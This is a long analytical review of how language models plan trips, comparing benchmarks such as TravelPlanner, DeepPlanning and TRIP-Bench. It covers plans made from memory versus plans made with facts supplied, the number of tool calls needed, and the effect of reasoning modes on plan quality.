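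Anne Hardy, a tourism professor at Southern Cross University, told CNN that research suggests 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. That figure matches SEO Travel's and may well come from the same test, which was almost two years old when she cited it. Hardy has also seen many AI suggestions for day walks that got the length, difficulty or weather conditions badly wrong. Such mistakes can be dangerous because some of Tasmania's remote walks have no phone coverage.

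### What models remember well

The same studies show that memory is useful. More than nine in ten of the places that GPT-4 named in Shanghai were on the map. Bassett (2023), in *AI can help you plan your next trip*, wrote that chatbots are likely to do better on destinations that are well documented online and to invent more when a place is small or remote. We would expect this if models learn common facts more reliably than rare ones.

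Tang and colleagues also asked 464 regular users of their system to compare its plans with GPT-4's. Users rated GPT-4 highest for its choice of places, with an average of 3.6, followed by 3.0 for the itinerary as a whole and 2.6 for how well it matched the request. The researchers' system, which had a database and a route optimiser, scored higher on all three, with 4.3, 3.8 and 3.5. GPT-4 also tended to choose mainstream places, which suit a first-time visitor to Shanghai better than someone who asked for an arty walk along the river's bridges and ferries.

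A plan made from memory is therefore a decent first draft for a traveller. They can use it to learn that the Nanjing Museum and the city wall are each worth a couple of hours, but they shouldn't rely on it to choose which morning to go.

### When a correct memory counts as an error

Many of the failure rates people quote come from sandboxes, where the scoring penalises memory by design. TravelPlanner, a widely used benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in 2024, counts a real hotel as an error if the hotel isn't in the benchmark's database, and DeepPlanning does the same.

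Zhang and colleagues alter DeepPlanning's databases to create obstacles, so an attraction could be closed in the sandbox on a day when the real one is open. A model that relied on its correct memory of the real opening days would then fail a task that an agent would pass by looking up the altered ones. The shopping products are invented, so a model that couldn't look them up would score zero however good its memory was.

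Other benchmarks have similar rules. The grading instructions in *TripScore* count any fact from outside the supplied text as a hallucination, even if it's true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ItinBench*, supplied models with data on 500 restaurants, 105 hotels and 322 attractions in Philadelphia and counted the plans that named anything else. Models given the entire dataset still did this in 6% to 52% of plans. The researchers acknowledge that these choices may come from the models' training data, in which case some of the restaurants counted as errors may be real.

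These rules are sensible. A travel agency's customers, for instance, can only book what the agency sells. Naming an unlisted hotel is a failure if the test is whether an agent sticks to its sources, but it isn't evidence that the hotel doesn't exist. A model tested on DeepPlanning without tools would score very badly, and its score would mostly measure whether it had memorised the benchmark.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel conversations, has a less strict rule. Its agents must look up any specific fact that a tool can check, but if the tool fails, they may give an estimate from experience as long as they label it as one. A fair closed-book test would also check each remembered fact against live sources and count facts missing from the test's database separately from false ones. The map search in *ITINERA* comes closest to this, but it checked only whether a place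 exists, not whether it would be open when the traveller arrived.

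## How much better are plans when the facts are supplied?

Few tests of whole plans are closed-book, so most comparisons give the model access to the facts in both conditions and vary how it gets them. In one, an agent has to find the facts with tools, and in the other, researchers put them in the prompt. The gap between the two scores shows how much goes wrong during the search. If a plan fails even with the facts in the prompt, the cause must be something other than the search.

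### TravelPlanner's two modes

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. An agent can use six tools to search a sandbox of nearly four million records, most of them flights. Twenty graduate students wrote valid plans for all the requests, so each request has at least one solution. The researchers then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because a looser budget would have allowed too many solutions.

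An agent that gathers its own facts has up to 30 steps to search, save what it needs in a notebook and write the plan. When the researchers supply the facts, the model has no search tools, and its prompt contains the restaurants, hotels, attractions and transport for the right cities. These are GPT-4-Turbo's results on the 1,000 test requests, with ranges that cover the easy, medium and hard ones:

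| Check | Agent gathers facts | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the plan is in the database | 31–37% | 72–79% |
| Nothing important is missing | 53–58% | 94–96% |
| The route between cities makes sense | 45–55% | 99–100% |
| The trip stays within budget | 4–10% | 25–37% |
| Each stay meets the hotel's minimum nights | 46–51% | 29–37% |
| Every constraint is met | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Supplying the facts multiplied the full-plan success rate by seven, but more than 95% of plans still failed. Scores on the first two checks improved a great deal because agents no longer had to search for the facts. An agent that stops searching too soon has to invent a hotel or leave it out. When agents did have to search, some kept looking for flights on the wrong dates, got no results and repeated the search until the run ended.

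Even when the model was given the facts, more than a fifth of its plans contained something that didn't match the database. In one case, the prompt listed the right flights, but the model gave the same flight number for the outward and return journeys.

Compliance with minimum-stay rules fell, possibly because plans with more real hotels had more chances to break them. An invented hotel has no recorded minimum stay to violate. The rule is also a global constraint, since the model has to compare a hotel's listing with the number of nights in the whole plan.

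The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model received part of the solution along with the facts. Requests for five- and seven-day trips name only a state, and an agent with tools has to choose two or three cities there. When Xie and colleagues supplied the facts, they also fixed the cities to match the student's plan. That probably explains much of the improvement in routes between cities. It may also explain some of the improvement in staying within budget, because the budget came from a plan for those cities, and other cities in the state may have no plan that cheap. A comparison limited to three-day trips, which visit a single city, would avoid this problem.

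### Later models with the same tools

Later models do much better at TravelPlanner while gathering their own facts. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained small models specifically for the task, as Zhu and colleagues had also done. These are the full-plan success rates on the 1,000 test requests:

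| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.4% |
| o3 | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 21.2% |
| Planner-R1, 32 billion parameters, trained for the task | 56.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' model, 7 billion parameters, trained for the task | 62.8% |

The set-ups differ slightly. For instance, Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a calculator and removed the notebook. Even so, GPT-5 with tools succeeded almost five times as often as GPT-4-Turbo with the facts supplied.

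GPT-5 met every condition the user stated in 71% of its plans, but only 23% of them passed all eight commonsense checks, which cover implicit constraints. Some of those checks enforce conventions that a traveller might not share, such as never eating at the same restaurant twice. A plan can break one of these conventions without any error of fact or reasoning.

Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the task. It solved 0.1% of requests before training and 19.7% after learning to imitate 1,198 successful runs by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores, and the success rate rose to 62.8%. The share of plans that passed every commonsense check rose from 0.1% to 87.4%.

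The database and search tools were the same before and after training, so the original model can't have failed because it lacked access to the facts. But the scores used in training came from TravelPlanner's own checks, so the model also had a chance to learn the unstated rules. On seven sets of general-knowledge questions, which the model answered with a Wikipedia search tool, its average accuracy fell from 41.9% after the imitation stage to 36.7%.

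Some recent agents still get stuck while searching. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of planning for groups, 13–27% of runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max ended because the agent kept repeating tool calls. Four other models almost always finished a plan.

### Has the gap between the modes narrowed?

Most later studies use only one of TravelPlanner's modes. An exception is *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026), which reports both for several systems on the 180 validation requests:

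| System | Agent gathers facts | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| EvoAgent | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| Behavior Forest | 91.7% | 94.4% |

ReAct is the standard agent loop, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. EvoAgent creates several specialised agents from one and combines their work. Behavior Forest plans transport, hotels, meals and attractions separately, and tracks the spending on each in a shared budget.

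Behavior Forest's gap is only five requests out of 180, a difference that could easily be chance. EvoAgent's is 39 percentage points, about ten times GPT-4-Turbo's gap in 2024. A narrow gap can therefore mean either that a system searches well or that it plans so badly that the facts hardly help.

Older models can also reach high scores. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the same requests with GPT-4o, using a pipeline that retrieves facts, drafts a plan and then repairs it up to eight times. However, a pipeline can be tailored closely to TravelPlanner because the benchmark has a short, fixed list of constraint types. Behavior Forest's success rate fell to 68.8% on the hardest level of ChinaTravel, another travel benchmark.

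*WorldTravel* (2026) compares the two conditions for general-purpose models without such a pipeline. It has 150 tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, each with 10 to 23 constraints that depend heavily on each other. The model either receives the relevant facts as text or calls tools that return screenshots of web pages, in which it has to spot details such as a sold-out time slot. These are the shares of itineraries that met every timing constraint:

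| Model | Finds facts in web pages | Facts supplied as text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 8.0% |

People scored 77.9% on a sample of 30 tasks, so the tasks are difficult but feasible. Part of the gap comes from reading images, which a tool that returned text would avoid. Scores are also low because the researchers blocked time slots until many tasks had only one valid itinerary. These percentages don't count prices or hotel choice, so the success rate for full plans would be lower.

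### Failures with every fact in the prompt

Natural Plan, a 2024 benchmark from Google DeepMind, includes the tool results in the prompt, so models don't have to search for information and missing facts can't explain their failures. The tasks are to plan a trip, arrange a series of meetings or find a free slot in people's calendars. In the original tests, GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%. No model reached 5% on trips with ten cities.

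Later work improved the plans without adding any facts about the trips. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro write many candidate plans. A program graded them, and the model then combined and revised them. With the facts supplied, this method solved more than 98% of the tasks in both Natural Plan and TravelPlanner. The improvement came from more attempts and from feedback on them.

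Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TripTailor*, also put facts in the prompt, but possibly not all the facts the task required. They collected real itineraries for 40 Chinese cities and asked models to plan trips for similar travellers. Each model received the available trains and flights, 50 to 70 attractions, eight restaurants per day and ten hotels. The lists included every place in the real itinerary, so a good plan was always possible.

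Some of the failures clearly came from not using the supplied facts. GPT-4o stayed within the supplied data in 96.6% of its plans but kept meals within the requested price range in only 44%, even though the prompt gave the average price at each restaurant and at least half of the restaurants were in range. 21.5% of GPT-4o's plans passed every check on feasibility and good sense, which didn't include the length of the route.

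The routes are harder to interpret. Successive stops in GPT-4o's plans were on average 17.1 km apart in a straight line, compared with 7.3 km in the real itineraries. DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini did slightly worse. Shen and colleagues attribute the longer distances to how poorly the models handle geography.

But the sample entries for attractions and hotels contain no address or coordinates. One describes a park in the Wuling Mountains, part of the vast municipality of Chongqing, without giving its distance from the city centre. Each restaurant entry lists the five nearest attractions, but this is only a partial clue to where places are. A model would otherwise have to remember their locations, so the long routes may partly be due to gaps in its memorised knowledge.

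Shen and colleagues' own baseline fits that explanation. They had GPT-4o mini choose the attractions, then used location data to pick nearby restaurants and a central hotel. The average distance between stops fell from 4.0 to 1.8 times that of the real itineraries. The procedure also split the task into smaller steps, so the location data may not account for all of the improvement.

### What other travellers' routes add

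Coordinates alone don't produce short routes, according to *TP-RAG* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper gave models about 36 candidate attractions for each of 2,348 requests, with coordinates, opening hours and suggested visit lengths. GPT-4o's plans still had a distance gap of 68% from the theoretically shortest route. This suggests that the lack of a map may not fully explain the TripTailor results.

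Every model in the experiment received the candidate places. Some also received routes that real travellers had described online, as lists of place names in order. The experiment therefore measures what examples add once a model already has the basic facts:

| Model | Popularity score, places only | Popularity score, with eight routes | Invented places, places only | Invented places, with eight routes |
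|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 58.0 | 0.32% | 2.05% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.5 | 55.2 | 0.38% | 3.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 0.55% | 2.31% |

The popularity score measures how many of a city's leading attractions appear in the plan. The routes raised it, as expected, since tourists tend to visit popular places and a model can copy their choices. GPT-4o's distance gap hardly changed, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 68.8% to 65.3%.

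The increase in invented places may be partly an artefact of the routes, because Ni and colleagues deliberately left errors in them and a route can also mention a real place that isn't among the candidates. A planner that needs bookable places would still have to check the extra names.

Without the routes, GPT-4o invented only about one in 300 of the places it named. In *ITINERA*, a much larger share of the places GPT-4 recalled from memory were missing from the map. The models, tasks and checks differ, but giving a model a list of real places is an obvious way to keep it from inventing them.

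Ni and colleagues also built EvoRAG, a system that uses the routes without leading the model to invent more places. The model drafts a separate plan from each route and one plan without any route. EvoRAG then scores the drafts, combines the better ones and revises the result over several rounds. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share of invented places returned to 0.4%.

### Telling a robot what it can do

The idea of supplying missing facts to a planner also applies outside travel. SayCan, a 2022 system from Google, used a language model to choose a robot's next action in a kitchen. The model might suggest a sensible action, such as picking up a sponge, with no information about whether a sponge was within reach. SayCan therefore multiplied the language model's estimate of how useful each possible action would be by a separate estimate of how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position.

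On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct plan 84% of the time with the second estimate and 67% without it. The second estimate removed about half of the planning failures, a far larger share than the supplied facts removed for GPT-4-Turbo in TravelPlanner. This is probably because the kitchen tasks were short and had no budget or timetable, so a plan made of possible actions was usually good. When the robot carried out the plans, it completed 74% of the tasks.

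### How much of the failure is missing information?

Choi and colleagues came close to separating the two causes within one system. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests and added parts one at a time:

1. The agent searched once and wrote a plan. It succeeded on 20.6% of requests.
2. A second copy of the model checked the plan and sent it back for up to three revisions. Success rose to 31.1%, and further checks added little.
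3. If the checker decided that no valid plan was possible with the facts collected so far, the agent could search again, up to five times. Success rose to 44.4%.

In one example, the system suggested searching another city because no hotel in the chosen cities both offered a private room and accepted young children. Rewriting alone would not have fixed that plan. The extra searches also gave the model more attempts at planning, so the 13-point gain in the last step isn't purely due to information. More than half of the requests still failed.

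Better planning methods can even lower success rates when the facts are poor. EvoAgent did well with supplied facts in the Behavior Forest study, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 20.6% to 12.2% when it had to rely on a single round of searching. A sandbox may make this problem look worse than it is, because it contains few options. When Choi and colleagues switched to live web search, their system's initial lead over ReAct was modest, which they attribute to the abundance of options online.

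The two-mode experiments allow a rough estimate of the split. Let s be the success rate with the facts supplied and t the rate when the agent gathers its own. If failures to gather facts and failures to plan with them are independent, the agent gathers enough facts in a share t/s of tasks. For GPT-4-Turbo in TravelPlanner that is 0.6/4.4, or 14%. For GPT-5.2 in WorldTravel it is 19.3/32.7, or 59%. The tasks then divide as follows:

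| Outcome | GPT-4-Turbo, TravelPlanner | GPT-5.2, WorldTravel |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6% | 19.3% |
| Only the fact-gathering failed | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| Only the planning failed | 13.0% | 39.8% |
| Both failed | 82.6% | 27.5% |

"Planning" here covers everything that can go wrong once the facts are in the prompt, including arithmetic errors and ignorance of unstated rules. TravelPlanner's fixed cities and WorldTravel's screenshots make fact-gathering look worse than it was. But if the tasks that are hard to gather facts for are also hard to plan, fact-gathering fails more often than the table suggests.

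On these figures, planning is the larger problem for both models. Supplying the facts would prevent only 4% of GPT-4-Turbo's failures and 17% of GPT-5.2's. Information still matters, though. GPT-4-Turbo gathered enough facts for only one task in seven, so even a perfect planner that relied on its searches would have failed the other six.

Supplying the facts also helps more as planning improves. If GPT-5.2 planned perfectly but searched no better, its success rate would rise from 19% to 59%, and all the remaining failures would come from failing to find or read a fact.

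## How many tool calls does a plan take, and how does the number grow with the task?

The Nanjing plan gives a sense of how much an agent has to look up. These are the queries behind what the finished plan contains, before the agent compares any alternatives:

| What the agent looks up | Queries |
|---|---|
| Trains there and back | 2 |
| Hotel | 1 |
| Attractions | 5 |
| Restaurants | 3 |
| Journeys within the city | 10 |
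| Total | 21 |

The real minimum is slightly higher, at about 25 queries. Zhang and colleagues' printed plan leaves out the journey from Laomendong, the last sight of the first day, to the teahouse where the party has dinner. Their instructions require a journey between any two different places, so the total should be 22 queries. Since the road tool takes coordinates, the agent needs another query to locate Nanjing South station, and possibly one for the hotel. Unless the user has named the sights, it also needs a list of attractions before it can look up each one.

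Some of these queries have to wait for others. The agent needs the list of attractions before it can ask for their details, the coordinates in those details before it can search for nearby restaurants, and a restaurant before it can look up the journey there. An agent that makes calls in parallel wherever possible still needs four turns to collect the facts, compared with about 25 if it makes one call per turn.

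### Days, stops and cities

The count for the Nanjing plan extends to other trips. Suppose a trip lasts D days and has s stops (sights and meals) spread over C cities, and the agent already knows which places it wants. With tools like DeepPlanning's, it needs:

queries = 2s + D + 4C

Each stop takes one query for its details and one for the journey to it, so s stops take 2s queries. Each of the D − 1 nights adds one query for the journey back to the hotel. Each city adds four queries, for the train there, the hotel, the journey from the station to the hotel and the journey back to the station at the end. The train home adds one more, so a plan with c cities takes 2s + D + 4c queries in total. For Nanjing, with eight stops, two days and one city, that is 16 + 2 + 4 = 22.

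Planning a week in one city with five stops a day takes 81 queries, and splitting the week between three cities raises that to 89. The number grows linearly, and most of the growth comes from the stops. An extra day with five stops adds eleven queries, while a day with no stops adds at most one.

A longer trip can need fewer queries than a short one. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel planning conversations, includes a four-day plan for a couple flying from Beijing to Shenzhen. The plan depends on 19 queries, covering two flights, one hotel, three attractions, two restaurants and eleven different journeys. The number is low because the couple eat at the same duck porridge shop four times and the same noodle house twice. Trip+'s instructions ask for a different restaurant at each meal where possible, so a better plan would have taken more queries.

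### Alternatives and batches

The number of extra calls an alternative takes depends on what the first query returned. If the 06:19 train to Nanjing has too few seats, the agent needs no new query, because the original search also returned the day's other trains with their prices and seats. Replacing a closed museum with a sight across town takes about five calls: one for the new sight, one for a restaurant near it, and three for the journeys to the sight, to lunch and on to the afternoon's stop.

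DeepPlanning's attraction tool accepts one name at a time, so considering three candidates for each of the five sights takes 15 queries instead of 5. In contrast, one call to a shopping tool can return the details of a whole list of products, so comparing 30 shirts takes no more calls than checking one. For the six-item basket that Zhang and colleagues show, an agent might make 14 calls: one to fetch the user's profile, six to search, one to get all the product details and six to add the items to the cart. Handling coupons or delivery times would take more calls.

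The number of calls can therefore depend as much on the design of the tools as on the task. In TravelPlanner, a restaurant search covers a whole city at once and plans don't include journeys between the sights, so a trip to one city takes only seven lookups. Someone comparing call counts across benchmarks could easily take the low number as a sign that the trip is simpler to plan.

An agent can also save time by making calls in parallel. If it sends ten road queries in one turn, it still makes ten calls but waits only once.

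### Comparing every pair of places

The number of queries grows much faster if an agent looks up the distance between every pair of places to find the best route. With n places, the first can be paired with n − 1 others, the second with n − 2 that remain, and so on down to 1. Writing this sum forwards and backwards and adding the two gives n − 1 terms that each equal n. The number of pairs is half of that:

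(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

If the agent has already chosen a route that visits each of the n places once, it only needs the n − 1 distances between consecutive places.

| Places | Every pair | One chosen route |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |
| 30 | 435 | 29 |

The Nanjing trip involves ten different places, including the station and the hotel. Checking every pair would take 45 queries, while the plan needs 11. That is slightly more than n − 1 for n places, because the party returns to the hotel and the station. DeepPlanning allows 400 tool calls per task, enough to check every pair among 28 places but not 29. If one-way streets make the journey back different from the journey there, checking every pair takes twice as many queries.

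An agent rarely needs to look up every pair. Once it has the places' coordinates, it can calculate all the straight-line distances without another call and query the road tool only for promising routes. It can also group the places by district first. Splitting 30 places into five groups of six leaves 15 pairs in each group, or 75 in total instead of 435. Both shortcuts can miss a good route, for instance when two places are on opposite sides of a river with no bridge nearby, so the agent should still check the route it picks.

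Trip+ keeps the number of calls low by instructing the agent to look up only the journeys between neighbouring stops in the final itinerary. This is enough to check a route, but it doesn't help the agent find a good one.

The number of possible routes grows far faster than the number of distances between stops. Ten stops can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, but 45 distances are enough to calculate the length of every route. Once those distances are known, finding the best route takes only calculation, and more queries don't help.

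### Trips of three, five and seven days

The queries a plan requires can differ greatly from the ones an agent makes. Xie and colleagues compared the two in TravelPlanner. They set out how many lookups the reference plans imply for each trip length, and how many results GPT-4-Turbo saved in its notebook:

| Lookups | 3 days, 1 city | 5 days, 2 cities | 7 days, 3 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights and driving distances, reference | 4 | 6 | 8 |
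| Flights and driving distances, GPT-4-Turbo | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Restaurants, attractions and hotels, reference | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Restaurants, attractions and hotels, GPT-4-Turbo | 2.7 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Total, reference | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Total, GPT-4-Turbo | 3.7 | 6.6 | 9.3 |

The reference total for a trip to C cities is 5C + 2 tool calls. Each city takes three searches, for restaurants, attractions and hotels. The trip has C + 1 journeys between cities, including the one home, and each takes a flight search and a driving-distance lookup. Extra days in the same city would add no calls. The totals leave out the search for cities within a state, which the five- and seven-day trips also need.

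GPT-4-Turbo's figures count notebook entries, not tool calls. An agent that searched for a flight on the wrong date five times and saved nothing would have made five calls and no entries, so the model probably made more calls than the table's figures suggest. The entries show what the model kept for writing the plan.

Xie and colleagues write that the shortfall becomes more pronounced on longer trips. It grows in absolute terms, from 3.3 lookups to 7.7, but stays nearly constant as a share of the reference. GPT-4-Turbo recorded 53% of the reference number on the shortest trips and 55% on the other two.

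Most of the shortfall is in transport. GPT-4-Turbo saved at least 80% of the reference number of restaurant, attraction and hotel results at every trip length, but no more than 30% of the transport results. The reference number for transport may be too high, since a party that has decided to drive doesn't need a flight search. But even if each journey needed only one of the two lookups, GPT-4-Turbo saved enough results for only 50–60% of the journeys.

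Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model, had a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel runs by the model on DeepPlanning. The searches it skipped were often for the distance or travel time between two places, and it was more likely to skip these when the task required more attractions, though they don't report how much more likely. Searches about journeys are easy to miss because the user never asks for them, but they make up half of the 22 queries in the Nanjing plan.

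### When the user keeps changing the request

Real trips also change while people plan them. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the TripTailor data into a sandbox with 40 Chinese cities and 18 tools. A language model plays the user and sends up to 15 messages, adding conditions, withdrawing them or pointing out mistakes. Transport, hotels, attractions and restaurants each have one tool for searching and another for seeing what the traveller can book. A single hotel can therefore take two calls, one to find it and one to choose a room.

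In the hardest cases a conversation involves more than 150 tool calls. This figure describes the extreme, not the average, and Shen and colleagues don't give average calls for each difficulty level. They do give success rates. These are GPT-5.2's, the highest overall of any model they tested:

| Level | Days | Cities | Constraints | Every constraint met | A few violations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
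| Easy | 2–5 | 2 | 2–6 | 49% | 66% |
| Medium | 3–7 | 2–3 | 7–10 | 13% | 55% |
| Hard | 3–10 | 2–3 | 11–14 | 0–14% | 18–44% |

In the last column, a plan may break one user condition and contain two lapses in common sense, such as a badly ordered route, but it must still be feasible.

In the table, the number of constraints and the user's behaviour change along with the length of the trip, so the model's failures on longer trips can't be attributed to the extra calls alone. The hard level has four kinds of task. GPT-5.2 fully solved 14% of those in which the user reveals the conditions gradually, about the same as at the medium level, and 10% of those in which the user switches between two similar trips or merges them. It solved none of those with vague requests or those in which the trip is impossible until the user withdraws a condition. The user's behaviour seems to matter at least as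 much as the size of the trip, although there appear to be only about 50 tasks of each kind.

TRIP-Bench also has a table comparing its tool calls with those of eight other benchmarks. The table's heading labels each pair of numbers as maximum tool calls and average turns, but the appendix defines them as the most calls in a single step and the average calls in a whole conversation. Because these definitions conflict, the table isn't useful for comparing benchmarks.

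Trip+ has 153 conversations with 570 user messages, or nearly four per conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used far more calls than most of the other models, averaged 128.5 tool calls per conversation, or about 34 per user message. It averaged 48.7 turns per conversation, so it made between two and three calls per turn.

Chen and colleagues expect the first message to take the most work, because later ones mainly revise the plan. In the Shenzhen conversation, the user's second message is a request to add a botanical garden to the third day. If the rest of the day stays the same, the agent needs three new queries, one for the garden and two for the journeys to and from it. An agent that started again would need all 19. Trip+ instructs agents to reuse an earlier result instead of repeating an identical call.

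### Everyday travel questions

Most travel questions are much smaller than these. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* presents TravelBench, a set of requests people made on Amap, covering navigation and local recommendations as well as itineraries. One user wanted to know which train station was closest to a power plant's dormitory. The agent made three calls to answer, one each to find the power plant, the station and the route between them.

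Across four models, requests that an agent could answer directly took an average of 2.9 tool calls, and those that required follow-up questions took 4.2. A small share needed more than eight. A two-day trip that takes 25 queries is therefore far from typical, even though trips like it dominate the planning benchmarks.

TravelBench uses the number of calls as a rough measure of difficulty. GPT-5.1 averaged 74.3 points out of 100 on the requests that it could answer directly, but 64.9 on the 50 that drew the most calls. Among the requests that needed follow-up questions, the corresponding scores were 70.1 and 60.3. The lower scores support the idea that requests with many calls are harder, but mistakes may also account for some of the calls. A model that misunderstands a request or makes a faulty call may need several more to recover, and GPT-5.1 was one of the four models whose calls were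 used to rank the requests.

### Why a long series of calls is expensive

The model must reprocess every earlier result at each turn. In TRIP-Bench's hardest conversations, the input can exceed 200,000 tokens, or roughly 1,300 for each of 150 calls. Shen and colleagues ran the models they trained on only the easy and medium tasks, because the hard ones often need more than the 128,000 tokens those models can accept.

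Suppose each call adds r tokens and the agent makes k calls one at a time. The model processes r tokens after the first call, 2r after the second and kr after the last, for a total of r × k(k + 1)/2. The final input grows in proportion to k, but total processing grows with k². At 1,300 tokens per call, the model processes 14.7 million tokens over 150 separate calls. Making the calls in 15 batches of ten reduces this to about 1.6 million.

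This overstates the computation needed in practice, because software can store its work on the unchanged part of the input and reuse it. Chen and colleagues used this method, called prefix caching, for the models they ran themselves. It reduces the computation but doesn't shorten the input, so a model can still exceed its context window or lose track of a price it looked up a hundred calls earlier.

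### Calls required, made and allowed

The number of tool calls depends heavily on the agent. TravelBench's totals, which appear to cover three runs of each request, imply that GPT-5.1 made 3.0 calls per request when it could ask follow-up questions, while Qwen-Plus made 5.8 on the same requests. On DeepPlanning's travel tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 224 calls and Claude Opus 4.5 about 73, so an agent's average doesn't necessarily show how many calls the tasks require.

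Benchmarks also set limits, in units that aren't directly comparable:

| Benchmark | Limit |
|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 30 steps per task, including saving results |
| WorldTravel | 30 tool calls per task |
| Trip+ | 100 turns per user message, each with one or more tool calls |
| DeepPlanning | 400 tool calls per task |

A limit on tool calls is a poor guide to how many a task requires. DeepPlanning's limit is about 16 times the roughly 25 queries the Nanjing plan needs, which leaves plenty of room for alternatives and mistakes. If WorldTravel's tools returned about as much information per call, a plan of the same size would use most of the 30 calls WorldTravel allows.

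TravelPlanner's limit of 30 steps may be too low for its longest trips. The reference plan for seven days implies 17 lookups. If saving each result takes a separate step, an agent needs 34 steps before it can start writing the plan. But the limit can't explain the whole shortfall, because GPT-4-Turbo recorded only about half of the lookups even for three-day trips, which need just 14 steps for searching and saving.

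Of the travel studies, only TravelPlanner reports the number of lookups for tasks of different sizes, and its longer trips also cover more cities. DeepPlanning and TRIP-Bench report how success changes with difficulty, but not how the number of calls changes. In DeepPlanning, for example, scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the extra information agents had to retrieve.

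*TheMCPCompany* (2025) provides some direct evidence from outside travel. It tests agents on workplace tasks with thousands of tools, so many that an agent has to search for the right tool before using it. Agents needed more of these searches for composite tasks, which combine several pieces of work, than for simple ones. The travel benchmarks hardly test this kind of search, since their agents choose from at most 18 tools and can see all of them from the start.

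## Do agents that make more tool calls produce better plans?

On DeepPlanning's travel tasks, models that averaged more tool calls per task generally wrote better plans, as measured by composite score. GPT-5.2 was the extreme case, with the best score (85.8 out of 100) and roughly 224 calls per task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that planning real trips depends on gathering a lot of information, for example by validating times and checking connections.

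The Nanjing plan needs about 25 queries, and a one-week plan for one city with five stops a day needs about 81. GPT-5.2 therefore made far more calls than it needed to fill in its plans. It presumably used some of the extra calls to compare alternatives and check earlier results, but the plot can't show whether those calls improved the plans.

### Why the pattern across models isn't enough

The models in the plot differ in much more than how many calls they make. A more capable model may make more calls because it identifies more gaps in its information, and it may also be better at fitting the facts together.

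Suppose a model's score is s = αk + βq, where k is its number of calls, q is its skill at planning, and α is the true value of a call. Suppose also that more skilled models make more calls, so that k = γq. Replacing q with k/γ gives:

s = (α + β/γ) × k

A plot of scores against calls has a slope of α + β/γ, which is positive even if α is zero. For example, if calls have no effect on the score but each unit of skill adds one point and two calls, the plot still rises by half a point per call.

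Within a single model, the bias can run the other way, because long trips take more calls and are also harder to plan. The runs with the most calls may therefore have the lowest scores even if every call helped. In *CAREAgent* (2026), which tests an agent that writes clinical orders, runs with two or three tool calls scored best, and runs with four to nine scored much worse. The paper suggests that heavy tool use adds noise and disrupts the model's reasoning. But complicated cases probably take more calls and are harder to get right, which would produce the same pattern.

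Across models, using more tokens doesn't always go with better plans, either. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 agents on 800 travel requests, 533 of which have a solution. GPT-5.6 solved the most and used the fewest tokens per request of any top-scoring agent. Several weak models used five to seven times as many tokens and solved fewer than 10% of the solvable requests. Token counts are only a rough guide to the number of tool calls, since they also include the model's reasoning.

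### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models can run with or without written reasoning before they act. Comparing the two settings keeps the weights and the tools the same. These are travel results from DeepPlanning, all from January 2026 except those for Qwen3.5-Plus, which Zhang and colleagues added in March:

| Model | Composite score, reasoning off | Composite score, reasoning on | Fully correct plans, off | Fully correct plans, on |
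|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.1 | 85.8 | 0.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.1 | 75.1 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.1 | 61.8 | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29.6 | 47.4 | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.7 | 41.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 25.1 | 28.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 81.6 | 76.2 | 26.3% | 25.0% |

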